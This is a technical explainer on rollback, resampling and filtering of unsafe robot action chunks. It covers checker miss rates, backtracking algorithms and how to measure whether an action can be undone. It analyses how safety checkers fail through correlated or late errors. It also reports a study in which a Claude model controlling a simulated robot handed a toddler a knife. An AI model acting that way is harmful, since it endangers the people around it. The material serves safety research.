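# Recovery and rollback from unsafe outputs in robot action generation

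## Taking back an output in text and in physical motion

Recovery and rollback are ways to handle an unsafe output from a generative model (a program trained to produce new text, images or movements) after a safety checker has flagged it. A checker is any rule or second model that scores a proposed output or a developing situation. After a flag, the system can filter the output by blocking it or changing it to the nearest permitted one. It can resample, drawing another output from the same model in the same state. It can also roll back, returning to an earlier point and continuing from there.

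In a chatbot, these methods require only extra computation and a short delay, as long as nobody has received the text. Robots now use generative models too, but their output is motion. By the time the system flags an unsafe output, the robot's arm may have already moved, along with whatever it was touching. Moving the arm back does not repair damage such as a broken glass.

### Tokens and action chunks

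A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt. The software around it picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is called decoding. Because the draws are random, running the loop twice can give different answers. The unfinished answer is a list in memory, so the software can cut it back to any earlier point. This restores the earlier situation exactly, and the model computes the same probabilities again. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a reset marker. When the marker appears, the software discards the partial answer before it. With this method, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word.

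A robot policy is a learned model that maps observations, and often an instruction, to robot actions. Much of the work on recovery concerns policies called vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers usually build on a model pretrained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes in images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes models that only choose from a set of predefined skills.

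Early VLAs decoded actions the way they decoded words, as tokens. Their designers divided each dimension of a movement, such as the sideways travel of the hand or the opening of the gripper, into small bins and gave each bin a token. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a movement with D dimensions takes T × D tokens over T time steps under this scheme. For example, ten steps in seven dimensions take 70 tokens. Newer tokenizers compress the whole action sequence first, so they need fewer tokens.

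More recent VLAs start from noise, by a method called diffusion or, in a popular variant, flow matching. In training, software mixes a demonstrated movement with random numbers, and the network learns which way to push the mixture to get the demonstration back. In use there is no demonstration. The network starts from random numbers alone and pushes them, pass by pass, into a plausible movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a VLA that repeats this update:

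A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is a block of actions, o is the observation (camera images, instruction and joint angles) and v is the direction the network has learned. The variable τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, a finished movement. With δ set to 0.1, generating a block takes ten passes. The block holds 50 actions, and the robot can execute up to 50 a second. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales VLAs to 552 billion parameters, uses four passes.

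Such a block is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that a policy produces at once and executes in whole or in part before taking in a new observation. Token-based VLAs can produce chunks too, but a half-decoded list of binned tokens already contains some finished early actions, so software could delete from the end of it just as it does with text. When a policy instead refines the whole chunk together, all 50 actions stay somewhat noisy until the last pass, so it is more natural for a checker to accept or reject the chunk as a whole.

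Some systems combine the designs. The VLA in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains its large image-and-text model on discrete action tokens and uses a smaller flow-matching module to generate the movements. VLAs also compete with general-purpose models that were not built for robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra beat state-of-the-art VLAs at manipulation.

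### Proposed, committed, executed

Policies usually predict more actions than they execute. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, runs a VLA that predicts ten commands, executes five, then replans. A robot can discard the leftover commands without having to reverse any motion, but the commands it will execute while waiting for replacements are harder to take back.

The wait comes from the size of the models. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, note that π0 takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card to process its inputs, before it starts denoising, while its controller needs a command every 20 milliseconds. A robot can pause between chunks, which makes it slow and jerky, or it can keep executing the old chunk while the model computes the next. In the second case, the robot will carry out a few of the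 old actions before the new chunk is ready. Black and colleagues "freeze" those actions and have the model generate only the rest, so that it continues from them.

An output passes through three stages. It is proposed while it exists only as numbers in memory, committed once the policy can no longer replace it before it takes effect, and executed once it has taken effect. A chatbot has almost no committed stage, because a server can hold a whole answer until a checker has passed it.

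Suppose a robot is told to move a full glass of water from a counter to a table. Its policy has produced a one-second chunk of 50 actions that closes the gripper on the glass and lifts it too fast and at a tilt.

If the checker flags the chunk before the grasp, the whole motion is still only a proposal, and the robot is in much the same position as a chatbot. A filter can cap the speed and the tilt. Resampling from new random numbers may produce a gentler lift, and the glass will usually stay still in the meantime. Rollback only requires deleting the chunk. If the checker flags every new sample, the system needs a fallback, the behaviour that takes over when the policy is no longer trustworthy. Stopping is a good fallback at this stage.

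Suppose the flag comes during the lift, after the robot has executed 20 of the 50 actions, and a new chunk takes 320 milliseconds to compute. Black and colleagues cite about that figure as the best latency for OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. At 50 actions a second, the robot will execute another 16 actions before the new chunk is ready, so the policy can replace only the last 14. A filter between the policy and the motors can act sooner, for example by limiting speed. An emergency stop can too, but stopping suddenly is likely to spill a full glass.

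Resampling has also become harder, because the new chunk has to start from a tilted glass in motion and may follow a different plan from the old one. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one passes below it, so switching partway requires a violent acceleration. Their method steers the new chunk towards the old one, strongly at first and then less and less. This is sensible for smooth motion, but when a system is resampling because the old chunk was dangerous, it steers the actions that can still be changed towards the dangerous ones.

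Rollback during the lift requires a second movement with a full glass in the gripper, whereas text can simply be deleted. This movement can spill water or hit something, just as the first one could. Returning the arm to its old position also doesn't restore the earlier situation, because the gripper was empty before the grasp and now holds the glass. To empty it safely, the robot must set the glass down before letting go. If it opens the gripper too early, it may drop and break the glass.

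After the spill, all three methods are still useful, but only for what happens next. A filter can block the arm from carrying the glass over a laptop. Sampling from the policy again may produce a sensible way to put the glass down. Rollback can bring the arm back over the counter, but the water stays on the floor. The state may well be recoverable, in the sense that the task can still end safely, since somebody could refill the glass and finish the job. The spill is still irreversible, because refilling the glass does not bring back the water that ran under the floorboards.

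### What a robot gets back

"Rolling back a robot" can refer to restoring several different things, and they differ a great deal in how far anyone can restore them.

The arm's position is the easy part to restore, because a controller can store the joint angles as a checkpoint and later drive the joints back to them if the way is clear. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a wrapper around a frozen policy, whose parameters stay unchanged. The system plans a collision-checked path to a stored configuration and does not roll back if it finds none. It treats a stored configuration as safe if its predicted risk was below a threshold, which the paper distinguishes from a formal certificate.

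Moving the arm back does not undo what it did to objects. A cup that the robot knocked over stays down until something picks it up, and picking it up is a new manipulation task that can also fail. Lou and colleagues state that rollback restores the robot's configuration, while irreversible changes to objects remain as hazards or failures. They use "hazard" to mean an event that risks damage or loss of control, such as a collision or a drop, whereas a missed grasp that harms nothing is only a task failure.

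Some policies respond only to the latest observation, but others also keep a history in memory. *Physical AI* (2026) writes such a policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), where the history hₜ contains past observations and past actions. It includes past actions to help the policy tell whether the robot or something else moved an object. Since this memory is data, software can restore or erase it exactly. *Rewind-IL* (2026) moves the robot back to an earlier verified state and then restarts the policy with its internal state cleared.

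Erasing the undone motion from the policy's memory keeps the policy from having to act on a history in which the arm reaches out and then retreats for no reason that its training covered. But erasing also discards useful information. *Physical AI* gives the example of lifting an object, where the measured force helps to infer the weight. If a robot has already lifted a full glass, wiping its memory loses that measurement. Zhang and colleagues made the opposite choice for text. They keep the discarded passage in the model's context while it writes the replacement, because the passage can help the model produce a safer one. A robot that restarts from an identical state may also repeat its mistake. Lou and colleagues rely on the randomness of their policies to produce a different continuation, and they concede that a deterministic failure may repeat.

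No checkpoint exists for the wider world, which keeps changing during a rollback. While the arm retreats, coffee cools, water may run towards a socket, and a person who lunged to catch a glass may now be standing in a path that was clear a moment ago. Experiments can hide the time a rollback takes. In *SafeLoop*, the step counter covers only the policy's ordinary steps, so a rollback takes physical time but doesn't count as a step.

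### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before robots used learned policies. During a long computation spread over many machines, one of them will sometimes crash. The standard protection is to save checkpoints to storage that survives the crash and restart from the latest usable one. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews these methods. Rolling back restores the machines to an earlier state, but it cannot take back what they have already sent to the outside world. The survey gives the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out.

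The survey models the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the others but never fails, keeps no state for them and cannot roll back. Before sending it anything, the system must ensure that it can recover the state from which it is sending, whatever fails afterwards. This is called the output commit problem. It usually delays the output while the system makes that state recoverable.

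Under the survey's definition, a set of machines is in a consistent state if, whenever one machine's state reflects receiving a message, the sender's state reflects sending it. If the sender rolls back to a time before it sent the message, the receiver must roll back too. For a robot, every motor command is a message to the outside world. If the robot pushes the glass, retreats and erases its memory, the policy has no record of the push, but the glass can't return to its earlier state. Keeping the memory, or at least carefully observing the scene again, repairs the record but doesn't undo the push.

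The parallel is limited because Elnozahy and colleagues deal with machines that crash and fall silent, and expressly exclude those that keep running and send wrong messages. Their methods keep a system consistent with the messages it has already sent, assuming it was right to send them. With a flagged robot action, the message itself was wrong. Checking output before release still carries over, but the delay is much easier to tolerate for text. A one-second wait for a chatbot's answer is annoying, whereas a robot that must issue a command every 20 milliseconds cannot wait that long. Black and colleagues note that slow output from a robot can lead to hot coffee being spilled in someone's lap.

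### Scenes that reset and scenes that do not

Many experiments on robot recovery use LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out written instructions in tabletop scenes. Its tasks come in suites called Spatial, Object, Goal, 10 and 90, and researchers often train a policy on some of them and keep others back to test it on unfamiliar scenes.

A simulator keeps the outside world in the same memory as everything else, so the output commit problem disappears. The program can save the position and speed of every object and later write them back, which returns a fallen cup to upright. It is therefore important to know whether a simulated "rollback" restored a saved scene, because no physical robot could have recovered that way. In simulation, Lou and colleagues move the arm back through its joint positions and restore the saved scene only as a fallback. On hardware, they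 have only the joint controller.

Simulators also supply exact contacts and object positions, from which a program can label every collision and drop, whereas Lou and colleagues had to label clips from their real robots by hand. Delays can also matter less in simulation. Black and colleagues describe the standard simulated benchmarks as quasi-static, meaning that little happens unless the robot acts, and they built twelve faster-moving tasks because a slow policy loses so little on the usual ones. A method that resamples ten times before each movement could score very well on LIBERO and still drop the glass in a kitchen. Simulation does make it easier to run many trials. Lou and colleagues ran 384 simulated rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, for each method, compared with 25 for each task on the physical robots.

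Experiments on text also allow a perfect reset, and they are good for measuring how often a checker errs and what is lost when an answer is discarded. They are a poor guide to how a model will behave when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in writing, but one of the smaller ones brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home, but the models and situations were the same in both tests.

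Physical trials are slow, and the samples are small. An irreversible change, such as a spill, also lasts for the rest of the attempt. Before the next attempt, somebody has to wipe the counter, refill the glass and put it back roughly where it was.

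## The mathematics of resampling and text rollback

Before a robot executes an action chunk, the system can discard it and draw another, repeating until a checker accepts one or time runs out. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. How much it improves safety depends on three quantities: the probability u that a draw is unsafe in the robot's current state, the share m of unsafe draws that the checker misses, and the share f of safe draws that it wrongly rejects.

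### Rejection with an imperfect checker

An accepted draw is either unsafe and missed, with probability um, or safe and rightly passed, with probability (1 − u)(1 − f). The chance that the checker accepts any given draw is therefore:

A = um + (1 − u)(1 − f)

If the draws are independent, the system needs 1/A of them on average, and a share um/A of the accepted outputs is unsafe.

A checker might miss one unsafe chunk in ten (m = 0.1) and reject one safe chunk in twenty (f = 0.05). In an ordinary state, where one draw in ten is unsafe, the probability of accepting a draw is A = 0.01 + 0.855 = 0.865. The system then needs about 1.16 draws on average per accepted chunk, and about 1.2% of accepted chunks are unsafe, down from 10% without the checker. But a task may take 50 chunks, and if each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unsafe chunk is 1 − (1 − 0.0116)^50, or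 about 44%.

If the gripper is wedged between a full glass and a shelf, so that 95% of draws are unsafe, A falls to 0.095 + 0.0475 = 0.1425. The system then needs about seven draws on average to accept a chunk, and two thirds of the chunks it accepts are still unsafe, even though the checker's accuracy is unchanged.

The checker's contribution is easier to see in the odds of unsafe to safe:

odds after checking = u/(1 − u) × m/(1 − f)

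The second factor depends only on the checker. Here it is about 0.105, so checking divides the odds that an accepted chunk is unsafe by about 9.5. In the wedged state, those odds fall from 19:1 to 2:1. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more chunks cannot lower the odds further. To reduce the unsafe share of accepted chunks to 1% in this state, the checker could miss only about one unsafe chunk in 2,000.

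Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in computer programming. They let language models rewrite a program until it passed a set of basic tests, then tested it more thoroughly. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

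### When to stop drawing

A working system has to limit the number of draws and switch to its fallback if the checker rejects them all. With a limit of N, it ends up with a safe chunk with probability (1 − um/A)(1 − (1 − A)^N). This is what happens in the wedged state:

| Draws allowed | Executes a safe chunk | Executes an unsafe chunk | Uses the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
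| 3 | 12.3% | 24.6% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 52.3% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this rule for language models. On average over tasks, the success rate with N draws is at most N × m below what a checker with no misses would achieve, where m is the checker's miss rate. If m is very small, a few draws therefore work almost as well as they would with such a checker, but with many draws the misses limit the success rate.

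If holding still is safe, the wedged robot should stop drawing samples early, because each extra safe execution comes with two unsafe ones. The system doesn't know u, but a run of rejections is evidence about it. Stroebl and colleagues model this with tasks that are either easy or hard for the generator. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%.

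The same calculation works for a robot. Suppose 5% of its states are bad, like the wedged one, and the rest are ordinary. The probability that the robot is in a bad state is 25% after one rejection, 68% after two and 93% after three, so three rejections in a row are a good reason to stop. In the programming experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even with no penalty for computation, and when the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best limit was zero.

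### Errors that draws share

The 44% figure assumes that u is the same for every chunk and that the checker's errors are independent. Cameras and learned checkers can easily violate the second assumption. For example, a checker that fails to detect clear glass might miss every unsafe chunk in one task in ten and none in the other nine. Its average miss rate would still be 0.1.

In the ordinary state, the share of tasks with an unsafe chunk would then fall from 44% to about 10%, because the errors all occur in the same tasks. In those tasks, however, at least one of the 50 chunks is almost certain to be unsafe. The checker also accepts over 95% of the chunks it checks, so no run of rejections would warn of the problem.

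Checking each chunk twice doesn't help with this either. Requiring two passes would cut m from 0.1 to 0.01 if the errors were independent, but m stays at 0.1 if the checker can't detect the glass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore treats repeated checks of one candidate as dependent. Adding a second checker with a different sensor would be more useful than running the first one again.

Draws can also be too similar. If a policy produces nearly the same movement whatever random numbers it starts from, ten draws help little more than one. In the formula, u is then close to 0 in some states and close to 1 in others, so an average over all states does not describe either group.

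### Whole outputs, single steps and the best of N

A system can check a long output once it is complete, or check each step as it is generated. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches using a toy task. A model generates a string of D digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Rejecting whole strings takes 2^D attempts on average, each requiring D model calls. With a perfect step-by-step checker, which detects whether a partial string can still be completed acceptably, the system needs about two tries per digit. For 20 digits, that is about 40 model calls, compared with about 21 million when checking only whole strings.

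Checking each step also changes how often each acceptable output appears. Suppose the model writes three random binary digits and every string is acceptable except 111. Rejecting 111 and resampling the whole string gives each of the other seven an equal chance. A step-by-step checker accepts 1 and then 11, because 110 is still possible, but forces the next digit to be 0, so 110 appears a quarter of the time and the others an eighth each.

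In text, this only skews the distribution of answers. A robot that works this way can enter positions with only one safe exit as often as a robot without checks, and it must then take that exit. It will spend more of its time in places where one missed detection or slight slip is enough to break something.

Best-of-N works differently again. The system draws N outputs y₁ to y_N, scores them all and uses the one with the highest score:

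y = argmax s(yᵢ), for i from 1 to N

With perfect scores, best-of-N returns a safe output whenever at least one draw is safe, which has probability 1 − u^N. For ten draws in the wedged state, that is 40%. The other 60% of the time, plain best-of-N returns an unsafe chunk, because it always returns one of its draws. A robot that uses it also needs a minimum score below which it switches to the fallback.

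When the checker's scores are imperfect, best-of-N sampling may select the output with the most inflated score, and a larger N makes such outputs more likely to appear. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that favours high scores without always taking the highest. Always taking the highest is better when the scores are accurate, but when they are inaccurate, a certain degree of softness best balances higher scores against the checker's errors.

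Best-of-N can also change a model's behaviour only to a limited extent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The bound is 1.4 for ten draws and only 3.6 for a hundred. Best-of-N can therefore do little to help a policy that almost never proposes a safe action.

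### How small errors grow

In the simplest case, each accepted chunk has the same 1.2% chance of being unsafe, so the chance of at least one unsafe chunk is 11% after 10 chunks, 44% after 50 and 90% after 200. To keep that chance below 1% over 50 chunks in the ordinary state, the checker would have to miss fewer than two in every thousand unsafe chunks.

Errors can also build up without any single step looking wrong. Step-by-step methods often rely on a value, the chance that the model will finish with an acceptable output if it continues from the current partial one. If the values are exact, the system can weight each possible next token by its probability under the model times the value of the partial output it would create. The finished outputs then have the same distribution that rejecting whole outputs would give, without the enormous number of attempts.

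In practice, developers train a second model to estimate the values. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in these estimates can affect the output. In its first example, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is acceptable if it has no *c*. The estimated value is slightly too high whenever the latest letter is *a*.

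Suppose the estimate is 10% too high, so the system picks the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 letters this is hard to notice, since chance alone commonly moves the count by five. In 10,000 letters, the system writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, and chance would move the count by only about 50. Almost every string of this length is therefore untypical of the correct distribution. The strings still contain no c, so the error reduces accuracy and variety but does not let forbidden outputs through.

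The second example is closer to a safety monitor that reacts late. The model writes random 0s and 1s, and the target distribution has a 1 in about 73% of positions. The estimated value is correct but arrives one step late, so it doesn't yet reflect the latest digit. When the system compares 0 with 1, both have the same estimated value, so it picks at random and does no better than a model with no checker. One step later, the estimated value shows whether that digit was a good choice, but a system that can only move forwards can't go back and change it.

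### Stepping back up the tree

Botta and colleagues had earlier tried rollback in text generation. When their checker rejected a partial output, the system erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the model's most probable ones. Someone had to choose how many tokens to erase and how often. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, instead uses the values assigned to partial outputs to set the probability of backtracking.

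VGB treats generation as a walk on a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a token or a block of tokens, and the leaves are finished outputs. Half the time, the walk stays where it is, a technical device that guarantees it settles down. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring point, with these weights:

- back up to the parent: V(y)
- down to the child that adds token a: π(a | y) · V(y, a)

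Here y is the current partial output, π is the model's probability and V is the estimated value. If the values are exact, the weights of all the children add up to V(y), so the walk is equally likely to go back or forward. If V(y) is too high, the walk becomes more likely to go back.

In the late-score example, VGB cannot distinguish good digits (1s) from bad ones (0s) when it writes them, but backtracking lets it keep more of the good ones. When it moves after writing a 0, it deletes that digit about 65% of the time, compared with about 41% after a 1.

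In VGB, each branch has a weight equal to the model's probability of the partial output at its lower end times the estimated value of that output. At each point, the walk chooses among the branches that meet there in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A leaf has only one branch, so the time spent there is proportional to the model's probability of the finished output times its final score. Errors in the estimated values at intermediate points therefore change how long the walk takes, but not the relative frequencies of the finished outputs.

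The idea comes from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to pick random solutions to logic puzzles, given only rough estimates of how many solutions each partial answer still allowed. Their walk is the special case of VGB in which the model gives every token equal probability and every finished output is either acceptable or not. Their estimated counts correspond to the estimated values in VGB.

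### What Rohatgi and colleagues prove

The main theorem on VGB assumes that the score for finished outputs is exact and that every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For an output of H steps, VGB then gets as close as desired to the correct distribution in a number of moves that grows roughly as H² · (1 + ε)⁴. The walk may end partway up the tree and need to be rerun, so the total number of moves grows roughly as H³. A refinement reduces this to H².

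Both conditions are hard for a safety checker to meet. If the final check misses 10% of unsafe outputs, VGB will reproduce the distribution that this faulty check defines, including the unsafe outputs it misses. The second condition requires detecting every dead end, because a dead end has a true value of zero and any estimate above zero is wrong by more than any fixed factor.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not require the exact final score and needs the estimates to be accurate only on average. Its bound on running time grows roughly as H⁵. Under these conditions, VGB is guaranteed to give most good outputs a reasonable fraction of their correct probability, but it may not match the distribution closely.

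The accuracy of the estimates also has to be averaged over the outputs that the system is meant to produce. In one constructed case, the estimates are almost perfect on average over the model's ordinary outputs but useless on the rare good ones. A developer who tests a checker on a robot policy's usual behaviour measures accuracy only over ordinary outputs, and so can miss this failure.

Particle filtering can provide such guarantees without backtracking. It develops many partial outputs side by side, dropping those with low scores and copying those with high ones. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for this method than VGB's, and because the copies run in parallel, the time grows with H instead of H². In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, though, more accurate estimates did not seem to produce more correct answers, so the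 theory does not yet predict performance on real tasks.

Backtracking has produced moderate measured gains in text generation. When Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for sentences without the letter "e", VGB produced more coherent sentences than the one-way method. When the model wrote test cases for computer programs, VGB matched the correct spread of lengths better, but the other two measures barely differed. These gains largely required extra computation. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) added backtracking to particle filtering and raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 49.1% to 52.3%. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that fill in a text in any order, where the walk goes back by blanking out a filled position.

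### Where the argument stops working for robots

When generating text, VGB can backtrack from any point and restore the earlier state exactly, using only extra computation. The same is true for plans that a robot has not yet carried out, if a simulator or a learned model predicts the result of each chunk. The system can then search through sequences of chunks and execute only the one it chooses.

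Even then, any error in the predicted physics adds to the checker's misses. The search could also take too long. A plan of ten chunks needs on the order of a hundred moves on the tree. If each move took the 46 milliseconds that the π0 policy needs just to process its inputs, the search would take 4.6 seconds, and the scene would have to stay still throughout.

The proof no longer applies once the robot executes the chunks, because it requires every branch to work in both directions. A robot cannot undo breaking a glass, and a retreat that leaves the glass slightly moved ends at a different point from the one the robot left, with a different value. VGB also visits bad points freely and backs out of them, which is harmless in text, but a robot can cause an accident just by reaching such a point. Particle filtering has a related problem, since it would need several copies of the physical environment.

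*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) illustrates the value of rollback with a system that must take n steps along a path. Each try moves it one step forward or into a dead end, with equal probability. If the system can always return to the last good point, it needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for a 20-step path. If it can't return, it completes the 20 steps in about one of every million attempts.

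Robots are somewhere in between, because they can undo some mistakes. Let q be the share of dead ends that are permanent. The robot completes each step with probability 1/(1 + q), and all n steps with probability (1 + q)^−n. It finishes a 20-step path 82% of the time if one dead end in a hundred is permanent, but only 15% of the time if one in ten is.

Rollback can still help a robot because moving the arm into open space may lower u, which resampling leaves unchanged. If u falls from 0.95 to 0.1, about 1.2% of the chunks that pass the same checker are unsafe, instead of two thirds. This would explain why Lou and colleagues saw fewer hazards in simulation with rollback than with resampling in place. The improvement has to outweigh the risk of the return movement, and it depends on the danger coming from the arm's position. If the danger is a glass balanced on the edge of the counter, u may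 be just as high when the arm comes back for the glass.

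## When an action can be undone

A robot's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on what share of its mistakes are permanent. Estimating that share requires defining what it means to undo an action and having a way to tell which actions can be undone, preferably before the robot takes them.

### Degrees of reversibility

Suppose an action a changes the state of the world from s to s′. The action is reversible to degree p within K steps if some policy gets from s′ back to s within K steps with a probability of at least p. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility as the highest such probability:

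φ(s, a, K) = max over π of P(return to s within K steps | action a in s, then policy π)

With no limit on the number of steps, they call an action reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Many robot actions fall in between. Suppose a robot has picked up a glass and tries to put it back. Each try takes 50 steps. The robot succeeds 80% of the time, still has the glass in its gripper 15% of the time and drops it 5% of the time. The pickup is reversible to degree 0.8 within 50 steps and 0.92 within 100. With unlimited tries, the figure reaches only about 0.94, because the robot eventually drops the glass in the other 6% of cases.

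The formula uses the best possible policy, but a real robot's policy may be much worse. Tipping a cup over is reversible only if the robot can set it upright again. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines irreversibility relative to a robot's own skills. In the paper's example, a rover at an unstaffed Moon base removes a power module from a live unit, which ruins the connector. Astronauts could replace the connector but the rover can't, so the removal is irreversible for the rover.

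Undoing an action also has a cost, which may have no upper limit. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give the example of a shopping agent that orders an item and then has to undo the order and put the item back in its cart. If the item hasn't shipped, cancelling, searching again and re-adding it costs 3 units. If it has shipped, having to return it raises the total to 12. But the item may sell out as the agent adds it, and then the agent has to search again. The agent will succeed eventually if every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs, but the total cost can't be known in advance. For a robot, even eventual success is doubtful, since each failed grasp may push a glass closer to the edge of the table.

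Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, which list every action's possible effects, a list that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. They certified that returning to the earlier state was at least possible for 900 actions, but that the effort of returning had an upper limit for only 383 of those. They certified 158 actions as irreversible and left 813 undecided.

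### Exact return, equivalent states and recovery

Restoring the exact original state is too strict a standard for physical objects. A joint never stops at precisely the same angle twice, and a glass put back on a counter will be slightly off its old spot. A system has to accept any state that is close enough to the original, or equivalent for the purpose at hand. Somebody must decide what counts as equivalent. Refilling a spilled glass is enough if the water was for drinking, but not if it was a laboratory sample.

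Software agents face a similar choice. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse exactly, such as creating a file, from those it can only compensate for, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. Other actions, such as settling a payment, can be neither reversed nor compensated for. A better planner doesn't help once the agent has taken one of these actions.

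Recoverability is a different question, because it concerns the task ahead. These are the possible combinations for a robot that has to deliver a glass of water:

| What the robot can get back to | The task can still end safely | The task is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier state, within the precision of its joints | It reached over an empty counter and can withdraw its arm | The only glass had already broken, and the arm can still move to and fro above the pieces |
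| An equivalent state | It emptied the glass into the sink and can refill it | The only glass had already broken, and the robot emptied a jug that it can refill |
| Neither | It spilled water under the floorboards but can refill the glass and deliver it | It dropped and broke the only glass |

If the task was recoverable before an action, and the robot can safely return to that earlier state in time, the task is still recoverable afterwards, because the robot can carry on from there. So in the first two rows, the task is lost only because the glass had broken earlier.

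Irreversible actions can also be essential to a task. The lunar rover cannot retrieve cargo after handing it over, and making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A robot that refused every irreversible action would be safe but nearly useless.

Even when a robot can return to an earlier state, it may need to take a different path. Nair, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *TRASS*, taught a robot to fit blocks together by knocking assembled blocks apart in simulation and training a model on the recordings played backwards. The method worked in 75% of trials on a physical robot. They warn that it fails for cracked eggs, mixed ingredients and welded parts. It can also fail for an ordinary drop, because the reversed recording shows the block floating up into the gripper, whereas a robot has to reach down to get it back.

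Researchers can measure recoverability directly in simulation. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks, restored saved states from each attempt and let the policy continue from them. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the estimated chance of success stays at 10% or less. They then trained a predictor on the model's internal activations and counted how many of its alarms came before that point. At a sensitive setting, the predictor raised an alarm in time for 88% of failures, but it also raised one in 64% of successful attempts. At a strict setting, the figures were 33% and 14%.

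These estimates apply only to OpenVLA, and a better policy might recover from more of the same states. All the failures were attempts that ran out of time after 520 steps, so the results provide little evidence about hazards. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) turns the restored states into a benchmark that starts each policy from a recorded failure and groups the results by recovery level.

### Learning from the order of events

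A physical robot can't restore a saved scene to test whether it could have undone an action. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead estimate reversibility from the order of images in ordinary recordings. An image of a whole glass always comes before one of the same glass in pieces, but images of an arm on the left and on the right can come in either order.

The method takes two observations from the same recording, shuffles them and trains a network to predict which came first. The network learns a precedence estimate ψ(s, s′), the probability that s′ comes after s when both occur in one recording. The score for an action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s), the probability that s comes after s′, over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The score is about 0.5 when the agent moves freely between the two states and close to 0 when it never goes back.

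They prove that this score is at least half the probability that the current policy returns to s. A score of 0.01 therefore means that the policy returns at most 2% of the time. Extending the result to all policies requires an agent that tries every action with at least some probability ρ:

score ≥ ½ · ρ^K · φ(s, a, K)

This guarantee weakens quickly as undoing an action takes more steps. With ρ = 0.1, an action that a good policy could always undo in three steps may score as low as 0.0005. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a position in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where undoing one push takes at least 17 moves. The bound is practically zero at that length, but their learned scores still closely matched the true reversibility of Sokoban moves.

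An agent's habits can also look like physical limits. If an agent always visits one room before another, the network may classify the move as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents that are still learning and behave somewhat randomly. Demonstrations for a robot policy don't come from agents like these. If every recording moves a glass from the counter to the table, putting it on the table will look just as irreversible as smashing it.

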